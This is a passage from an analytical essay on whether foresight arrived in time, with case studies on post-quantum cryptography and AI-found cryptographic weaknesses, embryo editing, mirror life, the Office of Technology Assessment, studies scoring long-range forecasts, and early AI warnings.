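Governments became involved nine years later, in August 2015, when the NSA announced that it planned to change its encryption. In December 2016 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets American civilian standards, invited proposals from anyone. It accepted 69 for the first round and encouraged cryptographers to attack them. NIST's *Workshops and Timeline* (2017) lists six conferences on the work between April 2018 and September 2025.

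Because NIST took several years to choose, researchers had time to find weaknesses in the candidates. In 2022 Ward Beullens broke Rainbow, one of the finalists, in a weekend on a laptop. A few months later Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru broke another candidate, SIKE, in about an hour on a single processor core. If NIST had chosen in two years, it might have chosen Rainbow or SIKE.

NIST published its first three standards for cryptography designed to resist quantum computers in August 2024, almost thirty years after Shor's paper. Two of them, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, depend on mathematical grids called lattices. Two computers can use ML-KEM to agree on a secret key, while ML-DSA produces digital signatures. NIST later picked HQC, which uses different mathematics, as a backup for ML-KEM.

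### Why the deadline comes before the computer

A spy can copy encrypted messages today and keep them until a quantum computer can decrypt them. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that, according to the NSA, adversaries are already doing this. Encryption that fails in 2040 may therefore expose secrets sent in 2026.

The Canadian mathematician Michele Mosca put the problem as a sum, which gives the latest safe date to begin changing systems:

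latest start = arrival of the quantum computer − years the data must stay secret − years the change takes

Suppose, using invented but plausible figures, that a codebreaking quantum computer arrives in 2040, medical records must stay secret for ten years, and a hospital needs ten years to change all its systems. The hospital should have started in 2020, four years before it had a standard to adopt, so in this example thirty years of warning was not quite enough.

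Engineers have changed encryption before signatures, which are less urgent because a future computer cannot forge a signature on a payment that a bank has already checked. By December 2026, ML-KEM protected about 70 percent of the browser traffic reaching Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for many websites, according to *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026). *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) notes that post-quantum signatures were still much less common.

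Browsers were easier to switch to post-quantum cryptography than factory controllers and bank hardware, because a few companies can update most browsers. In June 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to move their most important systems to post-quantum encryption by 2030 and post-quantum signatures by 2031, and everything else by 2035. NIST's transition plan, published that October, deprecates RSA and elliptic curves after 2030 (Ivezic, *NIST IR 8547 Final*, 2026) and disallows them after 2035 (EconoTimes, *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035*, 2026).

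### AI finds an attack on the new mathematics

A lattice is a regular grid of points, here in hundreds of dimensions instead of two or three. Someone can easily pick a grid point and move slightly away from it, but it is very hard for anyone else to work out which point it was. NIST's standards use structured lattices, in which a pattern repeats. This keeps the keys short, but cryptographers had long worried that an attacker might exploit the pattern.

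On 30 November 2026 the AI company Anthropic published four papers on lattices, with results from an unreleased version of its model Claude. One paper describes a quantum algorithm that does exploit the pattern. Call the size of the repeating block *n*. Cryptographers had expected the cost of an attack to grow roughly exponentially with *n*, but with the new algorithm it grows far more slowly. If one leaves out many factors that matter in practice, the difference looks like this:

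| Block size *n* | Exponential growth: 2 to the power *n* | Slower growth: *n* to the power log₂ *n* |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2²⁵⁶ | 2⁶⁴ |
| 512 | 2⁵¹² | 2⁸¹ |

Doubling the block squares the cost in the middle column, but in the last column it multiplies the cost by only about 131,000.

The factors left out of the table are enormous. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a new panel of 21 cryptographers, had received the results two weeks before publication. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the attack would take well over 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations against even the weakest versions of the standards, far more than already known attacks need. The standards also get their extra security by using more blocks rather than larger ones, so the new algorithm gains less against them.

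The panel nevertheless expected someone to improve the attack soon. It advised organisations to keep moving to the new standards, because a quantum computer could break RSA far more easily. It also advised them to choose the highest security level they could, combine methods that use different mathematics, and build systems in which they can replace one method quickly. *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026) reports that Anthropic considered the two standards among the strongest available but had become somewhat less confident in their long-term security. Anthropic's other three papers strengthened the case for unstructured lattices, which are slower to use.

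On 3 December NIST (2026) stated that it had assessed the results and "remains confident" in its standards. The new analysis came two years and three months after those standards were published in August 2024. But nobody can use the attack without a very large quantum computer, so cryptographers still have time to respond. Ryan advised companies to do nothing for now, since a rushed change carries a greater risk of mistakes.

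Earlier, in July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on HAWK, a signature method that NIST was still considering. The attack halves the effective strength of HAWK's keys, so they would have to be twice as long, which removes much of HAWK's appeal, according to CyberScoop. No one was using HAWK yet, so acting on the discovery took almost no work.

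### A second threat to the old encryption

On 2 December, the NSA and two other American agencies announced that AI companies had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography now in use. Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that they had found the weaknesses separately while testing unreleased models (Anthropic, 2026). The weaknesses do not affect the post-quantum standards or pose an immediate threat to the public.

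The companies and the government have not said which methods are affected. The security researcher Christopher Soghoian thinks this secrecy could lead to panic and expensive, hurried upgrades. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (2026), he points out that NIST's statement names no vulnerable algorithm and does not seem to address the private findings.

Nobody preparing for quantum computers in 2006 had planned for AI systems that find flaws in ordinary encryption. The replacement encryption addresses both threats because it uses different mathematics, and it was ready when the AI threat appeared because cryptographers had already spent eighteen years working on the quantum one. Anthropic and OpenAI now intend to change their own systems by the middle of 2027, and Cloudflare (2026) has moved its deadline from 2029 to 2027.

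Officials set the government's 2030 and 2035 dates mainly by guessing when a quantum computer would arrive. That timetable looks less prudent now, because the new weaknesses may make the old encryption unsafe sooner. According to Soghoian, NIST will soon publish an earlier schedule.

### Edited embryos: a norm without enforcement

In 1967, Marshall Nirenberg asked whether people were ready to change their own genes. The question became practical after 2012, when biologists developed CRISPR, a cheap and fairly precise tool for cutting DNA. An edit to an adult's blood cells is not inherited, but a child who develops from an edited embryo may pass the change on to later generations.

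In April 2015 researchers in Guangzhou reported that they had edited human embryos that could not have developed into babies. That December the American, British and Chinese science academies held a summit in Washington. David Baltimore, who had helped organise the Asilomar meeting forty years earlier, chaired it. The summit's organisers declared that it would be "irresponsible to proceed" with pregnancies from edited embryos until scientists had resolved the safety questions and society broadly agreed that the use was appropriate. They supported laboratory research on embryos that would not be implanted.

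The wording was somewhat open to interpretation. In February 2017 a committee of the American academies concluded that trials might be acceptable for serious inherited diseases if there were strict oversight and no reasonable alternative. Critics objected that the academies had dropped the condition about public agreement after only fourteen months.

He Jiankui, a biophysicist at a university in Shenzhen, began recruiting couples in March 2017, using a forged ethics approval. On 25 November 2018, just before a second summit opened in Hong Kong, he announced the birth of twin girls. He had tried to disable a gene that HIV uses to enter cells, because their father had the virus. Clinics already had a simple way to prevent a father from infecting his child, so the girls had little to gain. The edits did not match the natural mutation that gives some people resistance, and no one could be sure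 of their effects. A third child was born to another couple in 2019.

He Jiankui's project did not meet even the looser conditions of 2017. Several American scientists knew about his plans, and some advised him against them, but none warned the public. Baltimore told the Hong Kong summit that there had been "a failure of self-regulation by the scientific community".

Chinese guidelines from 2003 prohibited what He did but set no penalties. In December 2019 a court in Shenzhen convicted him of practising medicine illegally, sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan. China then changed its criminal law, and since March 2021 anyone who implants an edited embryo has faced up to seven years in prison. Also in 2021, a World Health Organization committee recommended an international system for reporting suspected violations, which would have been useful to the scientists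 who knew about He.

Most other rules are national. Since December 2015, Congress has barred the Food and Drug Administration from considering applications for such trials, through a clause it renews in the budget. In 2020 the bioethicist Françoise Baylis and colleagues found policies in 96 countries. Of those countries, 75 prohibited using edited embryos to start a pregnancy, five of them with possible exceptions, and none explicitly permitted it.

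The norm was arguably effective. CRISPR is widely available, and many laboratories and fertility clinics had the skills to edit embryos, yet only one scientist is known to have produced edited children in the years after the summit. His colleagues condemned him, and his punishment probably discouraged others. But pressure to proceed has returned. In 2025 American start-ups, including Preventive and Manhattan Genomics, announced that they would study embryo editing, and several gene-therapy organisations called for a ten-year moratorium.

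### Mirror life: a warning ten years or more ahead

Many molecules come in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a pair of hands. Living things use almost exclusively one form of each. Their proteins, for example, are made of left-handed building blocks. Chemists can already make some mirror-image molecules, and *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) describes the hope that they will lead to better medicines. A mirror organism, in which all such molecules are reversed, remains hypothetical.

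In December 2024, 38 scientists published a warning in *Science*, together with a technical report of about 300 pages. They argued that the immune systems of people, animals and plants recognise germs partly by the shapes of their molecules, and might therefore respond poorly to mirror bacteria. The viruses and microbes that normally limit bacteria might also be unable to attack mirror versions. If mirror bacteria escaped and could feed themselves, they might spread widely, cause fatal infections in many species, and be impossible to remove.

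The scientists were uncertain about several of these steps, but they did not trust any form of containment enough to run the risk. They recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria unless strong new evidence showed them to be safe. They asked funders not to fund such work, but wanted research on individual mirror molecules to continue. They thought that building a mirror bacterium was at least ten years away. RAND's *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026) estimates ten to 30 years.

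The journalist John Bohannon had already described the danger in *Wired* in 2010, but nobody organised a response, and the American government later paid for early research towards a mirror cell. Kate Adamala, a biologist at the University of Minnesota who took part in that research, gave it up after studying the risks and co-wrote the warning in *Science*. Little was achieved in the fourteen years between Bohannon's article and that paper, because the people who could have built a mirror cell did not examine the danger in detail.

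Scientists responded much faster in 2024. They discussed mirror life at Asilomar in February 2025 and held meetings on it in Paris that June and in Manchester that September. A UNESCO bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium. John Glass, a synthetic biologist at the J. Craig Venter Institute and another co-author, said that "pretty much everyone agrees" that creating mirror life is a very bad idea.

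Governments have done less. *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* (Cara, 2026) reports that some scientists were pressing for a ban or heavy restrictions by June 2026, but Glickstein still described the policy discussions as "emerging" that November. The Biological Weapons Convention would prohibit a mirror weapon, but it does not prohibit making a mirror bacterium for peaceful research. *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity* (Nield, 2026) reports that scientists are also looking for ways to detect mirror organisms.

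### Is the warning premature?

Some researchers think it is too early to restrict research on mirror life. Andrew Ellington, a biochemist at the University of Texas, compared early restrictions to banning the transistor out of fear of cybercrime decades later. Ting Zhu, who makes mirror-image molecules at Westlake University in China, argues that a complete mirror organism is still very far off and that fear of it should not stop useful work on molecules. Other sceptics doubt that mirror bacteria would thrive in nature, where most of the food has the wrong handedness for them. The warning addressed this objection and concluded that there might still be enough food they could use.

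The 38 scientists did not propose banning the whole field, though Ellington's comparison would be a strong objection if they had. Giving up mirror bacteria would be a much smaller loss than giving up transistors, and with them computers, because chemists can make nearly everything the bacteria would provide in other ways. Agreement is also easier while such an organism is still far off, since hardly anyone yet has a career or a company that depends on building one.

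Zhu's concern is harder to answer. Some work on molecules also brings a mirror cell closer, so scientists must decide how far that work can safely go. Stopping too early could mean losing new medicines, but stopping too late could leave one laboratory able to build the cell alone. Most of those who agree that nobody should build one still have to settle where to stop.

### Time, numbers and remedies

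| | Quantum codebreaking | Edited embryos | Mirror life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Shor's paper, November 1994 | Summit statement, December 2015 | Paper in *Science*, December 2024 |
| Decision | New standards, August 2024 | He recruits couples, March 2017 | Creating a mirror bacterium, not yet possible |
| Lead time | 29 years 9 months | 1 year 3 months | Probably 10 years or more |
| Who must cooperate | Standards bodies, then every operator | Every laboratory and clinic with the skills | Few laboratories now, more later |
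| Technical remedy | New encryption | Embryo screening, for most inherited diseases | None known after a release |
| Uptake | Standards adopted, change incomplete | Nearly universal, with one known violation | Strong among scientists, little law |

Lead time alone does not explain the results. He Jiankui had almost fifty years of warning, counting from Nirenberg's editorial. Cryptographers had an easier task because they could offer new encryption that people wanted to install. Like the browser encryption of 1995, it protects those who adopt it even if others have not yet done so. Scientists who decline to edit embryos or build mirror bacteria get no such protection, because someone else can still do it.

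Restraint therefore becomes less reliable as more people acquire the skills. Suppose each laboratory has a 99 percent chance of obeying a norm, independently of the others. The chance that all of them obey is:

10 laboratories: 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 90 percent

300 laboratories: 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 5 percent

For edited embryos, one violation in 300 is bad, but the harm is limited to a few children and perhaps their descendants. If the 38 scientists are right about mirror bacteria, a single violation could be a catastrophe for everyone. The years before anyone can build such an organism would then be best used to set up controls that do not depend on every laboratory's good intentions.

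## Studies that compare many cases of foresight, 1972 to 2026

One could cite RAND's satellite studies to show that strategic thinking arrives in time, or orbital debris to show that it doesn't. A few researchers have tried to avoid relying on selected examples by comparing dozens or hundreds of cases. Some scored old forecasts, and others collected early warnings and traced what happened to them. The United States Congress went further and set up an office to study new technologies routinely.

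### The Office of Technology Assessment

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in October 1972 to give its members early notice of the good and bad effects of new technologies. Members had complained for a decade that the president had plenty of scientific advisers and they had almost none. One congressman said in the debate that Congress was "constantly outmanned and outgunned" by executive agency experts, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*. Six senators and six representatives, split equally between the two parties, oversaw the office. Over 23 years it produced about 750 assessments, background papers and other documents.

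Some of these can be dated against key decisions. The office published a study of applied genetics in April 1981, eighteen months before the first approval of a genetically engineered medicine. Its 1990 paper on orbital debris came 33 years after Sputnik and 29 years before the first large Starlink launch. In September 1994 it reported on security and privacy in computer networks, more than eleven years after the switch to TCP/IP but seven months before the National Science Foundation closed its internet backbone. The office's work came after the first decisions but before later ones. It worked mostly at the request of congressional committees, which probably had little reason to ask about a technology until it had become a political issue.

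In 1995 the new Republican majority wanted to cut spending, including Congress's own. The Office of Technology Assessment cost about $22 million a year, according to AIP's *On the Edge* (1995). Critics said that its reports came too slowly for legislators, that some were biased, and that other bodies did the same work. Senate Republicans thought the Congressional Research Service could take over many of the office's duties, according to *Technology Assessment and the Work of Congress*. The office closed on 29 September 1995 with 143 full-time staff (Office of Technology Assessment (1996)).

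The complaint about speed was partly fair, because a study that takes a year or two can inform a decision ten years away but not a vote next month. The record of the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, helps show whether others could do the same work. It took over technology assessment in 2002 and produced 16 assessments by 2019, fewer than one a year. It then created a larger unit and planned to expand it from 49 analysts to 140.

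Congress never repealed the law that set up the OTA, so it could revive the office by funding it. The House voted $6 million for this in 2019, but the final budget left the money out. In October 2026 members of both parties announced a proposal for a Congressional Office of Technology (Rep. Don Beyer, *Reps. Takano, Beyer, Casten, Foster, and Obernolte Lead Bipartisan Coalition*, 2026). Will reports in *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress’ tech expertise office is underway* (2026) that the sponsors want help with artificial intelligence in particular.

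### Collingridge's dilemma and his remedy

David Collingridge argued that people learn what needs changing about a technology only after change has become expensive, and he doubted that better assessment could solve this dilemma. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), he recalled that a British royal commission on motor cars in the 1900s thought the worst problem was the dust they threw up from untarred roads.

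He spends much of the book answering the dilemma, though people often quote it without his answer. Since forecasts will often be wrong, he wanted decision-makers to prefer choices whose mistakes they could discover quickly and correct easily. Henry Smyth had reasoned similarly when he opposed the hydrogen bomb in 1949.

Collingridge distrusted large projects that take many years to finish, such as nuclear power stations. Suppose, with invented figures, that a country can build one large power station for £1,000 million, or ten small ones for £120 million each, one after another. If demand grows as expected, the country will need all ten, and they will cost £200 million more than the large station. But suppose there is a 40 percent chance that demand will stop growing after the third:

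expected cost of small stations = 0.6 × 1,200 + 0.4 × 360 = £864 million

The large station costs £1,000 million whether or not demand keeps growing, so the small ones are the better choice. If there were only a 10 percent chance that demand would stop growing, the small stations would cost £1,116 million on average, and the large one would be better. Flexibility is therefore worth paying for when forecasts are poor, so the accuracy of forecasts matters even to somebody who distrusts them.

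Most criticism of Collingridge, including the UCLA Law Review article on technological risk, concerns his dilemma rather than the remedy he proposed. Audley Genus and Andy Stirling, two scholars of innovation, reviewed the works that cite him and concluded in 2018 that many had neglected or misread his practical advice.

That advice also has limits. A government can stop building power stations, but it cannot erase the knowledge of how to build a bomb. A company that pays for flexibility may lose to one that does not. A design can also be flexible in one way and rigid in another. Anyone could invent a new use for the internet without asking permission, yet engineers have spent thirty years trying to move it to longer addresses.

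### Scoring old forecasts

The political scientist Ithiel de Sola Pool led a Massachusetts Institute of Technology study of predictions made about the telephone between 1876 and 1940. Some of the best forecasts came from Alexander Graham Bell and the managers of the early telephone companies, who had to work out what the machine could do and who would pay for it. In March 1878, two months after the first commercial exchange opened, Bell described to investors a network of cables joining houses, shops and factories through a central office. A year later, William Preece of the British Post Office told Parliament that Britain had less need of telephones because it had plenty of messengers.

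Bell had an advantage over most forecasters because his company could build what he predicted. The telephone's effects on society were harder to foresee. Pool found that it helped businesses crowd into city skyscrapers and also helped people move to the suburbs, so a forecast of either effect alone would have been incomplete.

Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, found the same difficulty in a broader collection of American predictions. Fewer than half had come true or were coming true. Predictions about the effects of technologies were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technologies themselves, and specialists predicted developments in their own fields no better than other people did. This is discouraging for strategic thinking, which depends on predicting effects.

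The best-known test concerns *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book in which Herman Kahn, a former RAND nuclear strategist, and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, asked eight experts to rate each one on a five-point scale from "Bingo" to "What were they thinking?". About 45 of the 100 averaged at least "Okay", which he counted as accurate. The highest-rated forecasts included business computers and satellite broadcasts to the home, and the lowest-rated included human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives.

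About 80 percent of forecasts about computers and communications were right, compared with no more than about 50 percent in any other field. Albright suggested that forecasters could extend a trend of rising computing power and falling cost that was already steady by 1967.

In *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (2016), Luke Muehlhauser, who studied forecasting for a charitable foundation, examined how confident Kahn and Wiener had been. They had written that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 percent of the forecasts. If they meant that this many would come true, Muehlhauser wrote, they were hugely overconfident. But nobody had asked other experts in 1967 to judge the same list, so it is hard to say whether 45 percent was a good score.

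Forecasters who grade their own predictions tend to report higher accuracy. Hines, a professional futurist, and his colleagues rated themselves about 67 percent accurate, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil claimed 78 percent. Choosing easy questions also raises scores. When Luu scored a group of well-known forecasters, the economist Bryan Caplan got every prediction right, mostly by making cautious ones and betting against people who had made rash ones.

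Alexander Kott and Philip Perconti (2018) of the US Army Research Laboratory reached a more optimistic conclusion in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*. They took 81 forecasts for 2020 from a handful of works published in the 1990s, including a thriller. Ten senior Army scientists scored each forecast from 0 to 1, and the average was 0.76. Forecasts about technologies for gathering and handling information scored 0.87, compared with 0.65 for weapons, vehicles and armour, the same pattern Albright found.

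A 2013 study by Shannon Fye and colleagues found that only 14 percent of technology forecasts more than ten years ahead succeeded. Fye's group and Kott and Perconti defined success differently, which may explain why their results look inconsistent. Fye's group required the event to happen within 30 percent of the forecast period on either side of the predicted date, while Kott and Perconti required only that a working system exist somewhere in the world by the deadline. If someone predicted in 1990 that a device would appear in 2010 and it appeared in 2003, Fye's group would count a failure because the window opened in 2004, but Kott and Perconti would count a success.

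| Study | Forecasts | Correct | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wise | American predictions, 1890–1940 | Under half | Fulfilled, or on the way |
| Albright | 100 innovations, from 1967 for 2000 | About 45 percent | Average mark from eight judges |
| Fye and colleagues | Technology forecasts, 11 years or more ahead | 14 percent | Close to the predicted date |
| Kott and Perconti | 81 military technologies, from the 1990s for 2020 | 76 percent | Working system by the deadline, with partial credit |

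Kott and Perconti also made the task easier by dropping vague statements and combining similar ones. They left out nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and all discussion of strategy. They admit that they did not count technologies that appeared without being predicted, although missing one could be disastrous for an army. In 2025 they restated their finding for NATO to support using such forecasts to plan research. That seems reasonable, but a general who knows that a drone will exist still has to work out how an enemy will use it.

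### What forecasters can learn from the scores

Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, looked for studies that had tested many forecasts made at least ten years ahead, and concluded that he could learn little from them. Many forecasts were too vague. In 1964, for example, forecasters predicted that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, without defining reliable. Few forecasters said how confident they were, and few had a strong reason to be accurate, because nobody had planned to check. As far as he could tell, even the people who ran the most famous forecasting exercises had never scored their forecasts.

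Even clear forecasts are hard to judge without a comparison. In 1981 researchers sorted 18 possible developments in mental health care into nine that they expected within thirty years and nine that they did not. They were right about 13 of the 18, or 72 percent. Tossing a coin for each would do at least as well about once in 21 attempts, so the result is encouraging but not overwhelming.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected better data by asking experts for precise probabilities about world politics, including some events up to 25 years away. In 2023 he and three colleagues reported on forecasts from 1988 and 1997 about which countries would acquire nuclear weapons and whether borders would change. Specialists beat non-specialists on nuclear weapons but not on borders. These results favor expertise more than Wise's did, though Tetlock's group had deliberately chosen things that change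 slowly.

Technologies that change quickly are harder to forecast. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people for predictions about threats to humanity. Some were experts in a relevant field, and others were superforecasters, people with an unusually good record on short-term questions. By 2025 the answers to 38 of the 172 questions were known. According to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters had given a 2.3 percent chance, and experts 8.6 percent, that AI would perform at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad as early as it did, in July 2025. Both groups had overestimated progress on removing carbon dioxide from the air.

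On short-term questions, individual forecasters did no better than a simple formula that extended the current trend. The most accurate forecasters did not share a particular view about the chance of a catastrophe by 2100, so a government cannot settle a dispute about long-term danger by deferring to whoever has the best short-term record.

Accurate forecasts may still go unused. The RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) argues that decision-makers have neglected forecasts partly because forecasts do not show how a decision would change the outcome. A minister told that an event has a 20 percent chance of happening does not learn whether a new law would lower that to 10 percent or raise it to 30. The report recommends asking what would happen under each of several policies. The Franck Report did this in 1945, when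 it compared a surprise attack on Japan with a demonstration of the bomb.

### Early warnings and false alarms

The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* starts with harms and looks back for the first warnings. A second volume in 2013 added twenty histories, including those of leaded petrol and the mercury that poisoned people around Minamata Bay in Japan, to the original fourteen.

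Nearly all of these warnings were right, since the editors were looking for lessons from harm that governments had failed to prevent. A critic could reply that officials hear many warnings, and that acting on all of them would waste a great deal of money and ban useful things. In the 2013 volume, Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner tested this objection by gathering 88 cases that people had described as false alarms and examining whether governments had really acted against a danger that did not exist.

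They found only four false alarms. One was the 1976 American campaign against swine flu, in which the government vaccinated more than 40 million people against an epidemic that never came. The others concerned the sweetener saccharin, food irradiation and a maize disease. In most of the remaining cases, the risk was real, scientists were still arguing about it, or no government had acted on the alarm.

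This is good evidence that critics of precaution often use bad examples. It does not show that only four warnings in 88 are wrong, because Hansen and Tickner started with a list of complaints about regulation, not a sample of warnings. Under their rules, a mistaken warning that officials ignored would not count as a false alarm. Officials can also make a reasonable decision in response to a false alarm. In 1976 they faced a new flu virus, had a few months to make a vaccine and could not know whether the virus would spread.

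### AI Impacts' search for prescient action

In 2020 the research group AI Impacts looked for people who had done something about a danger long before it arrived. It wanted to know whether work on the risks of AI had any precedent. According to AI Impacts' *Preliminary survey of prescient actions* (2020), the researcher Rick Korzekwa spent about half an hour on each of 20 leads, which came from internet searches, colleagues and a reward for good suggestions. He gave every case a mark from 0 to 10 on seven criteria and calculated a weighted average:

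| Criterion | Weight | Share of the score |
|---|---|---|
| Years between the action and the threat | 20 | 45 percent |
| Little feedback while working on a solution | 10 | 23 percent |
| Complex prediction needed | 5 | 11 percent |
| New kind of threat | 3 | 7 percent |
| Severe threat | 2 | 5 percent |
| Little concern among other scientists | 2 | 5 percent |
| Solution useful only against this threat | 2 | 5 percent |

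Korzekwa also scored two cases the group already knew well, giving 7.24 to Leo Szilard's efforts to keep nuclear research secret and 5.70 to the Asilomar conference on genetic engineering. None of the new cases scored higher than Szilard's, and Korzekwa found no clear example of prescient action among them. The hotline between Washington and Moscow scored only 3.90 because the two governments set it up in response to a problem they already had.

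He thought six cases deserved more study: Alexander Fleming's warning about resistance to antibiotics, the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, two projects on encryption that can withstand quantum computers, preparations for solar storms, and efforts to save the Cavendish banana from a fungus. He could not score one of the encryption projects, the 2006 conference in Leuven, because he found too little information in 45 minutes.

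The scores measure how closely a case resembles acting early and alone on a difficult prediction, not whether the prediction was right. *The Population Bomb*, Paul Ehrlich's 1968 book predicting mass famine, scored 5.99, more than Asilomar. The scores also depend heavily on dates. Under Korzekwa's formula, an action taken ten years before a threat arrives scores almost two points more overall than one taken as it arrives, which is more than the gap of about a point and a half between Szilard and Asilomar.

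Korzekwa's half-hour assessment of Fleming's case got an important date wrong. The case scored 7.11, the highest of the new cases, partly because Korzekwa believed that Fleming's 1945 warning came more than twenty years before doctors documented bacteria resistant to penicillin. Doctors had already found resistant staphylococci in hospitals in the early 1940s, and by 1948 more than half the staphylococcal infections at one London hospital were resistant. A warning with no lead time would score about three points less than one made twenty years ahead. Korzekwa acknowledged such uncertainty, and for more than half the cases his highest plausible score was above his best guess for Szilard.

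### Was feedback usually available?

The survey's most interesting result is that people usually had some feedback, meaning a chance to learn from results before the danger arrived. The cases averaged only 3.8 out of 10 for lack of feedback, and none scored above 7. Korzekwa found some feedback even where he expected very little. Before Katrina, officials in New Orleans could learn from earlier hurricanes. Swiss planners preparing mountain defences could watch other countries' wars to see which weapons worked.

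AI Impacts offers two readings of this. Feedback may be common, in which case people preparing for advanced AI will probably get some too. Or AI may be unusual, as some researchers argue, because the first serious failure to control a very capable system could leave no chance to try again.

The histories of other technologies suggest that it matters what the feedback is about, which a single mark out of ten cannot record. Cryptographers could attack a proposed cipher before anyone used it, and biologists could feed altered bacteria to mice. Nuclear strategists got plenty of feedback from testing bombs, radars and telephone lines, but almost none on the most important question, whether deterrence would hold in a crisis, because they could only test that by having a crisis.

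There may also be a simpler reason the survey found so few efforts without feedback. People who see no sign of progress may give up or never find funding, and so leave little for a researcher to find. In an earlier article, AI Impacts asked whether such efforts are rare or usually fail, but twenty short reviews could not settle that question.

### Famous cases and hidden successes

Collections like these probably contain too many famous cases. Jonah Sinick and Luke Muehlhauser drew up a list of people who had acted on predictions ten or more years ahead, which Sinick posted in *Can we know what to do about AI?* (JonahS, 2013). Carl Shulman, a researcher on the future of AI, warned that many of these people were known because they had been right or influential, so the ratio of successes to failures in the list was "almost meaningless". Sinick thought this was too strong, but he and Shulman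 agreed that differences between the successes and the failures could still be informative.

The effect can be very large. Suppose that people issue 1,000 warnings and 100 are right. If historians remember half of the correct warnings but only 2 percent of the mistaken ones, they will study 50 correct warnings and 18 mistaken ones. Nearly three-quarters of the warnings they study will be right, compared with one-tenth of all the warnings issued.

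Successful prevention creates the opposite problem, because it may leave no disaster to study. Before 2000, companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars repairing computers that might misread the new year's date. Few serious failures followed, and people still disagree about whether the repairs prevented a disaster or were largely unnecessary. Korzekwa's survey included the case but gave it a middling score of 5.76, because the repairs were fairly easy and could be left until late. A collection of disasters like the European Environment Agency's would leave the case out.

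Judges who know the outcome of events also find it hard to disregard. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of a little-known war between Britain and the Gurkhas of Nepal, with four possible endings. Those told that a particular ending had happened judged it more likely than other readers did, even when he asked them to answer as if they did not know. A researcher who has read about Hiroshima may see more foresight in Szilard's 1934 patent than a sensible physicist could have seen at the time.

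Reading the original documents can correct some of this. When MIRI commissioned a set of case studies in 2013, Sinick began with the impression that the predictions in *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 study of population and resources, had failed. After reading it, he concluded that both its critics and its defenders had misrepresented it, and that its main claim was that if resource use kept growing exponentially, society would probably collapse by 2100.

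He also looked at Svante Arrhenius, the Swedish chemist who worked out around 1900 how carbon dioxide warms the Earth. Arrhenius got the basic relationship right, but he badly underestimated how fast people would burn fossil fuels and thought the warming would be good for humanity. If governments had followed his advice, they might have burned more coal, so his work should count as a correct early forecast but not as useful strategic advice.

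### Comparing AI with earlier technologies

Researchers who draw lessons for AI must also decide which technologies it resembles. In a 2024 RAND study, Vermeer compared nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering by asking how dangerous each was, whether it had both civilian and military uses, how hard it was to enter the field, and whether it had physical parts that governments could control. He concluded that none was a perfect match for AI. If dangerous AI needs huge resources and special equipment, rules like those for nuclear materials might work. If it becomes both dangerous and easy to obtain, genetic engineering would be a better model. If the risks turn out to be small, the internet would be a better model.

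Comparing several technologies is more useful than choosing one favourite analogy, but only if the old technologies are described correctly. Vermeer writes that the internet's risks to safety and national security were "largely unforeseen at its origins", but Willis Ware had asked in 1967 whether foreign governments would employ professionals to break into computer networks. Vermeer also treats genetic engineering at the time of Asilomar as having no military use, although the Soviet Union had approved its secret weapons programme about two years earlier. He does caution that lessons from genetic engineering need care, because both the technology and the threats have changed.

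Objections to comparing AI with nuclear weapons are common. In *AI and the A-bomb*, Klyman and Piliero (2024) point out that companies built 51 notable AI models in 2023, while governments built only two. They also note that anyone can copy a released model, whereas reactors and bomb fuel are hard to move unnoticed. They accept one important similarity, that both technologies need scarce physical inputs (enriched uranium or plutonium for bombs, and advanced chips for the largest AI models).

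Hatz replies in her 2025 review that a comparison can be useful even when two technologies differ. Deterrence theory provides terms for describing a rivalry precisely, and the failure of the Baruch Plan is a reason to avoid proposals that would preserve one country's lead. People can also learn about software by working out why nuclear inspections would not work for it. But her 43 sources may make the analogy look more useful than it is, because she included only works that used nuclear history to make recommendations about AI, which excludes anyone who studied that history and found nothing to recommend.

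She also noticed that earlier comparisons often looked at the scientists of the 1930s and 1940s, while more recent ones tend to focus on later arms treaties, inspections and the regulation of power stations. She suggests that AI may be developing so quickly that the most relevant part of nuclear history changes before researchers finish studying it.

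## Artificial intelligence, 1951 to December 2026: which analysis preceded which decisions

Written warnings about AI came longer before the key decisions than warnings about nuclear weapons, spaceflight or the internet did. The British mathematician Alan Turing suggested in 1951 that machines might take control, 71 years before the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT. But he and his successors wrote about thinking machines in general, while companies and governments since 2022 have had to decide about particular products, chips and files, sometimes within weeks.

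### Warnings from Turing to Bostrom

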